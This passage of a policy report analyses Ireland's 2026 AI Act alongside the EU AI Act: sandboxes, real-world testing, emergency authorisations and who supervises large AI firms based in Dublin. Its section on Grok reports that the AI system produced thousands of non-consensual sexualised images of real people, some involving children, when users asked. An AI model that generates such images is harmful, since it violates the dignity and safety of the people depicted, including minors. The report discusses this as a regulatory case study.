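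Head 35 also let the Office give SMEs, including start-ups, priority access. Lynch and Davis point out that section 46 omits this, although Article 62(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires it. The Galway start-up should still have priority, because Article 62 binds Ireland directly. If it and a large medical technology company both met the criteria and only one place was left, the start-up could insist on getting it. Its position would be stronger if the Minister's regulations stated the rule, since few firms with 12 staff will want to argue about EU law with the body choosing participants. Article 58 also makes access free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs.

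Companies that have just outgrown the SME definition do not get this priority in an Irish sandbox. The Omnibus gives it to them only in a separate sandbox that the European AI Office may set up for the AI systems it supervises.

### Is an Irish sandbox open yet?

Ireland's national sandbox had probably not opened as of early December 2026. The AI Office of Ireland was only four months old, and the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment had said in the Scheme that the sandbox could not start before the EU adopted detailed rules under Article 58. The European Commission had a draft of those rules by December 2025, and the Department expected a committee of member states to pass them in February 2026. The Omnibus has since required the rules to cover the governance of sandboxes as well. Regulations under section 46, which would appear in the Irish Statute Book, would be the clearest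 sign that the sandbox was about to open.

Ireland has until 2 August 2027 to set up a sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Union extended it through the Omnibus, which took effect six days before that date. Ireland can also meet the requirement by setting up a sandbox jointly with other member states, or by joining an existing one that gives Irish companies equivalent access.

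The 2026 Act allows the Office to establish a sandbox but does not require it to. Section 46 uses the word "may", whereas the Scheme stated that the Office "shall ensure" that Ireland had a national sandbox or took part in one at EU level. If August 2027 passed without a sandbox, Ireland would be in breach of EU law, but the Office would not have broken the Irish Act.

### Do sandboxes work?

The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, for new financial products. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), the economist Giulio Cornelli and three colleagues found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering it, relative to firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising capital rose by 50%. The study suggests that investors knew more about these firms and worried less about regulation.

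These effects are large, but they concern funding, not whether the products were safer. The regulator also chose the participants, and the qualities that led it to choose a firm may well attract investors too.

Spain has the closest precedent for AI. In 2025 it chose 12 high-risk systems for a sandbox on the EU AI Act, and it has used the experience to write practical guides for other companies. Ireland's Central Bank started a sandbox in December 2024 for seven projects to combat financial crime. The bank offered participants advice and data but did not relax any rules.

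With numbers this small, a sandbox can do little directly for the average company. Its main value is probably in what the regulators learn and publish. If the HPRA worked out with the Galway start-up how to test triage software for bias, later developers could use the method. But Article 57 allows the authorities to publish a participant's final report only if the participant agrees, so the Irish regulations should at least encourage participants to agree.

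### Testing on real patients

The start-up next wants to test its software in a crowded emergency department. To do this outside a sandbox, it can apply under section 48 to a market surveillance authority, either the HPRA or the Health Service Executive. The HPRA is the better choice for a test in a public hospital because the Health Service Executive has a conflict of interest.

This procedure originally covered only the stand-alone systems in Annex III, which include emergency triage. The Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. A company with software that looks for tumours in scans can therefore use it. The Omnibus leaves in place medical device law's own rules on clinical studies, so both companies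 may need a second approval.

The Omnibus also lets member states allow tests of AI in Section B products, such as cars and now machinery, but a state must first adopt a framework and notify the European Commission. Section 48 covers only tests under Article 60, so it does not provide such a framework.

The authority must refuse an application that fails any of the conditions in Article 60(4). It "may" approve one that meets them all, but section 48 sets no deadline for the decision. Under Article 60, 30 days of silence counts as approval, except in countries whose law does not provide for tacit approval. Section 48 does not provide for it, so the start-up would have to wait for a written answer and could run out of money in the meantime. A deadline of 60 days, for example, would give the HPRA time to examine the plan while limiting the applicant's wait.

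A test can last six months. The developer can extend it once, by up to another six months, if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Other conditions protect the people in the test:

- They must give informed consent, after learning the purpose of the test, how long it will last and what their rights are.
- They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and have their personal data deleted.
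- People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection.
- Qualified staff must oversee the test.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system recommends.

Consent is a serious problem for testing triage software, because unconscious patients cannot give it and Article 60 exempts only some law enforcement tests. The start-up would have to leave these patients out, although they are among those who most need to be ranked correctly. The test could therefore show that the software works well for sprained ankles but provide little evidence about how it handles strokes.

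The last condition is also harder to meet than it looks. A nurse can disregard the software's ranking, but if a heart-attack patient has already waited an hour because of it, the delay can't be undone. The safest plan would be for nurses to rank patients as usual while the software ranked them separately, and for the start-up to compare the two lists afterwards. The start-up should still ask for the patients' consent, because they would be taking part in a test.

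### Who can stop a test?

If the software causes a serious incident, the start-up must report it. It must also reduce the risk immediately or, failing that, suspend the test. Under Article 76(3), the authority can also suspend, end or change a test after a serious incident, or if it has reason to think the developer is not meeting the conditions.

The Irish procedure for stopping a test is slow. Section 49 requires the authority to send the developer a proposal with reasons and give the developer a chance to respond. If the developer does not respond, the proposal takes effect 14 working days after the notice. If the developer does respond, the authority can decide as soon as practicable and choose when its decision takes effect. A developer that stays silent could therefore keep testing for longer than one that responds. Section 49 has no exception for emergencies. An inspector might be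 able to use a prohibition notice instead, but those notices mainly cover the supply of products. A short clause allowing immediate suspension would have been safer.

A developer can ask for a review within 14 working days of a refusal or a decision to stop or change the test. The authority appoints an independent person, who can recommend that it reconsider. The authority chooses the reviewer and can reach the same decision again, so the Oireachtas' explanatory memorandum overstates the process by calling it an "appeals mechanism". A developer that did not respond to the proposal cannot ask for a review. An applicant that met every condition but was refused anyway also seems unable to ask for one.

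### Emergency use without full assessment

The third exception, in Article 46 of the EU AI Act, covers use rather than testing. A market surveillance authority can allow a high-risk system onto the Irish market before its conformity assessment is finished, but only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect people's lives or health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The exception will have little effect until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, because the Act doesn't require a conformity assessment before then.

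Suppose that in 2028 a flood cuts off several towns, and a company offers software that decides which emergency calls get a rescue boat first. The authority could authorise the software for a limited period while the company completed the assessment, but only after concluding that the software met the high-risk requirements. Head 43 of the Scheme was looser because a company had to show compliance only "to the extent feasible".

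The Galway start-up probably could not use this exception. If its software is a medical device, Article 46 allows only the exceptions in medical device law.

In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before they have authorisation, but they must request it during or after use without undue delay. For example, after a bombing, the Gardaí (the Irish police) might use unassessed software to search recorded CCTV footage for a suspect. If the Data Protection Commission then refused authorisation, the Gardaí would have to stop using the software immediately and discard all the results. Article 46 does not specify what happens to evidence that officers found by following up those results, so a criminal court might have to decide.

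The 2026 Act weakens this safeguard. Before refusing, the authority must notify the applicant of its proposal and allow up to 14 working days for a response. The duty to stop begins only with the refusal, so the Gardaí could apparently keep using the software for almost three weeks after the regulator proposed to refuse. Although the right to respond is fair to a company waiting to sell a product, it makes little sense for an organisation already using one.

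Section 55 of the Act, as published by the Houses of the Oireachtas, requires the authority to tell the AI Office of Ireland, the European Commission and the other member states about each authorisation it grants. The Commission and the member states then have 15 calendar days to object. If one of them does, the Commission consults the Irish authority and the companies involved, then decides whether the authorisation was justified. If the Commission decides it was not, the authority must withdraw it. The Commission has no deadline for deciding, so an emergency such as a flood could be over before it does.

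Head 43 would have required the authority to publish a summary of the reasons for an authorisation and its conditions, unless this would endanger public safety or national security. The Act omits this requirement, so the public may never learn of an authorisation, although the people whose emergency calls the software ranked would have good reason to want to know.

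## Who supervises the large AI companies based in Ireland?

The European AI Office in Brussels does most of the supervision under the EU AI Act, even though Google, Meta, OpenAI and X all serve EU users through companies in Dublin. It supervises their general-purpose AI models and most of the systems they build on those models. Ireland's power over these companies across the EU comes mainly from data protection law.

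### Models and systems

A general-purpose AI model becomes part of an AI system when a company adds an interface, instructions and filters to make a product people can use. The name "Grok" refers to both the models and the system. When the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into the training of Grok on X users' posts, it described Grok as a group of models, developed by the company xAI, that power a chatbot among other things.

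Only the European Commission, through the European AI Office, can enforce the duties on providers of AI models. Providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The higher maximum of 7% applies only to breaches of the bans in Article 5, which cover AI systems and not models.

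The table shows who supervises what under the EU AI Act.

| What | Supervisor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | European AI Office | The model behind a chatbot |
| A system from the model's developer or its corporate group | European AI Office, with exceptions | The developer's own chatbot |
| A system in a very large online platform or search engine | European AI Office | An image generator in a social network |
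| Most other systems | National authorities | CV-screening software from a start-up that pays to use a large company's model |
| An outside organisation's use of a system | National authorities | The employer in Cork that reads moods from video calls |

### What the Omnibus changed

The 2024 text of Article 75 gave the European AI Office powers over an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model, but it did not expressly exclude national authorities. The Digital Omnibus on AI made these powers exclusive. It also extended them to systems that use a model from another company in the same group, and to any system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model. The Commission gives a platform that status once it has about 45 million monthly users in the EU. The new rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to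 Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026).

EU lawmakers wanted supervision to be more coherent, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus. The Commission already supervised the models and the largest platforms, so it made sense for it to supervise the AI systems too.

National authorities still supervise some AI systems that a company builds on its own model. These are systems in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and some systems that financial institutions, police or border authorities provide. If a large AI company built software on its own model to look for tumours in scans, the Health Products Regulatory Authority would supervise that software in Ireland. These exceptions do not apply to systems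 in very large platforms.

If a large AI company in Dublin sells CV-screening software that it built on its own model, only the European AI Office can act against the company under the EU AI Act. If a Dublin start-up pays to use the same model in a rival product, the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) supervises the start-up's product in Ireland. The WRC also supervises employers that use either product. But if the large company uses its own software to screen applicants for its Dublin office, the European AI Office is responsible, because the provider and the deployer are the same company.

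The WRC might need to know how the large company's model works before it could judge the start-up's product. If it could not get the information itself, it could ask the European AI Office under Article 75(3). The Office would then have 30 days to supply whatever information it considered relevant.

A large company also faces a different procedure from the one in Part 6 of the 2026 Act:

- The European AI Office can accept binding commitments from the company and close the case.
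- It can fine the company for breaking any provision that applies to it, including the duty to support AI literacy, for which Irish regulators cannot seek a fine.
- It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is about €274,000 a day.
- Its fines do not need a court's confirmation. The company can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which can increase it as well as reduce it.

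These powers are stronger than the Irish ones and should be quicker to use, which is appropriate for companies that can afford years of litigation.

### What can Irish regulators still do?

An Irish regulator that suspects one of these companies of a breach can ask the European AI Office to act. The request must set out the facts, give well-founded reasons, and go through the AI Office of Ireland, the single point of contact. The European AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and must give reasons if it will not. That is a long time if, for example, a harmful new image tool is spreading through schools. Article 75 gives the Irish regulator no way to appeal against a refusal or to take the case itself.

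Irish authorities must also help the European AI Office with its own cases. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in Dublin after informing the Irish market surveillance authority, and can call on Irish authorities for help if the company obstructs the inspection. If Irish law requires a warrant, the judge may check that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

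Irish law does not fit these arrangements well. The Omnibus refers to "the market surveillance authority" of the country where a company is situated, but Ireland has 13. The AI Office of Ireland, the obvious body to inform, is not one of them. Section 76 of the 2026 Act, in the text published by the Houses of the Oireachtas, gives inspectors powers to help the Commission only with joint investigations under Article 74(11). The legislation promised for autumn 2026 could widen these powers.

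### Is there a lead regulator, as in data protection?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with one regulator, called the lead authority. This is the regulator in the country where the company has its main establishment, normally its EU headquarters. The lead authority investigates and drafts the decision, regulators in other countries can object, and a European board settles any disputes.

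Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many technology companies. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the commission reported talks with several global companies that it supervises in this role. The talks concerned model training and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

A company can therefore change its data protection regulator by moving to Dublin. In December 2024 Italy's regulator fined OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, €15 million, which OpenAI challenged. OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, so the Italian regulator passed the file to the Data Protection Commission to deal with any continuing breaches.

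The EU AI Act has no lead regulator of this kind. It applies to providers wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. Each national authority supervises the systems on its own market. If the Dublin start-up sold its CV-screening software in France, a French regulator could act against it without waiting for the WRC. Once the high-risk duties apply, the start-up will have to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened.

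The European AI Office is the nearest equivalent to a lead regulator, but its role does not depend on where a company has its headquarters, so a large AI company that moved from Dublin to Paris would keep the same supervisor. The move would mainly change which national authority received copies of the Office's information requests and details of serious incidents.

This stops a company from picking a lenient regulator by choosing where it is based. But it also puts smaller companies at one disadvantage. The start-up could face 27 countries' interpretations of the rules on CV-screening software, while the large AI company has a single supervisor for its own.

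### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could give Grok a photograph of a real person and tell it to undress them. According to Euronews, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour by early January, dozens of them involving children. X introduced restrictions after a public backlash.

The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the serious risks of their services. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle's article, published on 3 December, treats the investigation as still open.

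On 17 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry under data protection law into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Dublin company that, according to the Washington Examiner (2026), manages X's operations in the EU. The inquiry covers whether the company processed people's data lawfully, built data protection into the design and assessed the risks. A fine could reach 4% of worldwide turnover, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026). Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, told RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, that the Commission was acting as X's lead authority for the whole EU. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

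The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has also investigated X, but over other matters. X went to court over an investigation that began in December 2025, according to The Irish Times' *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of ‘kicking the can down the road’* (2026). The regulator opened another in September 2026 into whether X's age checks keep children from seeing pornography and violence.

Almost a year after the scandal, neither the Commission nor the Irish regulator appears to have fined X over the images. An informal request can be much quicker. In November 2026, the Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had paused this, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), though pausing one use of data is a much smaller concession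 for a company than admitting that it broke the law.

### What would the 2026 Act add?

The 2026 Act would add very little against X or xAI. The ban on AI that makes such images took effect only on 2 December 2026, so it does not cover what Grok did in January. If the same thing happened now, the European AI Office would have exclusive competence, both because xAI and X belong to the same corporate group and because Grok is part of a very large platform. Irish regulators could only request action and help with inspections. The Data Protection Commission could still use its powers under data protection law, which the Omnibus leaves in place.

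The European AI Office would have to show that Grok's safeguards were inadequate, which may be simpler than proving that X assessed its risks badly. The maximum fine would be 7% of turnover. But for AI in very large platforms, the preamble to the Omnibus makes the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point. That assessment is of little use if it omits the AI system, as Vergnolle found with Grok. The preamble also requires the company's consent before officials can use information from a case under one of the two laws in a case under the other, so the Commission might have to ask X for the same evidence twice.

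Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new ban when it could have enforced its existing rules more vigorously. The ban makes the legal test clearer, but the Commission is responsible for enforcing both laws against X, so a clearer test will achieve little if the Commission is slow to apply it.

The 2026 Act matters more for smaller companies and for users of AI at work. If a company in Limerick sold a nudification app built on someone else's model, an Irish inspector could order it off the market. If an Irish advertising agency used Grok to make a fake nude of an actor, an Irish regulator would supervise the agency but not Grok. The case would probably go to Coimisiún na Meán or the Data Protection Commission, neither of which can yet seek a fine under the 2026 Act.

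### Does Ireland depend too much on these companies?

The Irish government relies heavily on taxes from companies that its regulators supervise. In recent years, ten corporate groups have paid more than half of Ireland's corporation tax, and US technology companies are among the largest payers. This raises the concern that the state will be lenient with them, even if no minister tells a regulator to drop a case.

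Some of the state's decisions have encouraged this suspicion. Ireland spent years in the EU courts arguing that Apple did not owe it €13 billion in tax, and lost in 2024. In 2025 the government appointed a former head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland as one of its three data protection commissioners. Industry experience can help a regulator, but the appointment made it harder to persuade critics that the regulator is independent of the companies it supervises.

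Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, not Ireland, now supervises the largest AI companies for chatbots and social networks. Its role does not cover data protection, where Ireland still leads, or medical devices, another of Ireland's main export industries. The Commission also faces pressure over its enforcement. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and European Newsroom reported that the EU's enforcement had caused a backlash from the US administration.

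Independent adjudicators and the courts decide on fines, which the government emphasised when it approved the Bill, as Lynch and Davis record. This is a limited safeguard because an adjudicator sees only the cases that a regulator brings, and a regulator that feared driving away investment would be more likely to avoid opening a case than to ask for a small fine. The better safeguard is that other countries' authorities can act on their own markets. If the WRC ignored a problem with the Dublin start-up's software, the French regulator could still stop its sale in France.

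Defenders of Irish regulators can also point to the Data Protection Commission's fines, which total more than €4 billion. The fines show that an Irish regulator is willing to punish companies that matter to the economy, but other countries' regulators deserve some of the credit. The European board made the Irish regulator increase its fine on WhatsApp, and in 2023 it required a fine on Meta when the Irish draft had proposed none. By contrast, no other regulator objected to the 2025 fine on TikTok. That decision also restricted TikTok's transfers of data to China, but the Irish regulator was reconsidering the restriction in June 2026 after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

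Under the EU AI Act, no European board can make an Irish regulator open a case or raise a fine. How often Irish regulators ask the European AI Office to act will be the best evidence of whether they are doing their part in supervising the largest companies. The AI Office of Ireland could publish the number of requests in its annual report without naming the companies. If that number stayed at zero for several years, the critics would have a stronger argument, because so many of these companies have their headquarters in Ireland.
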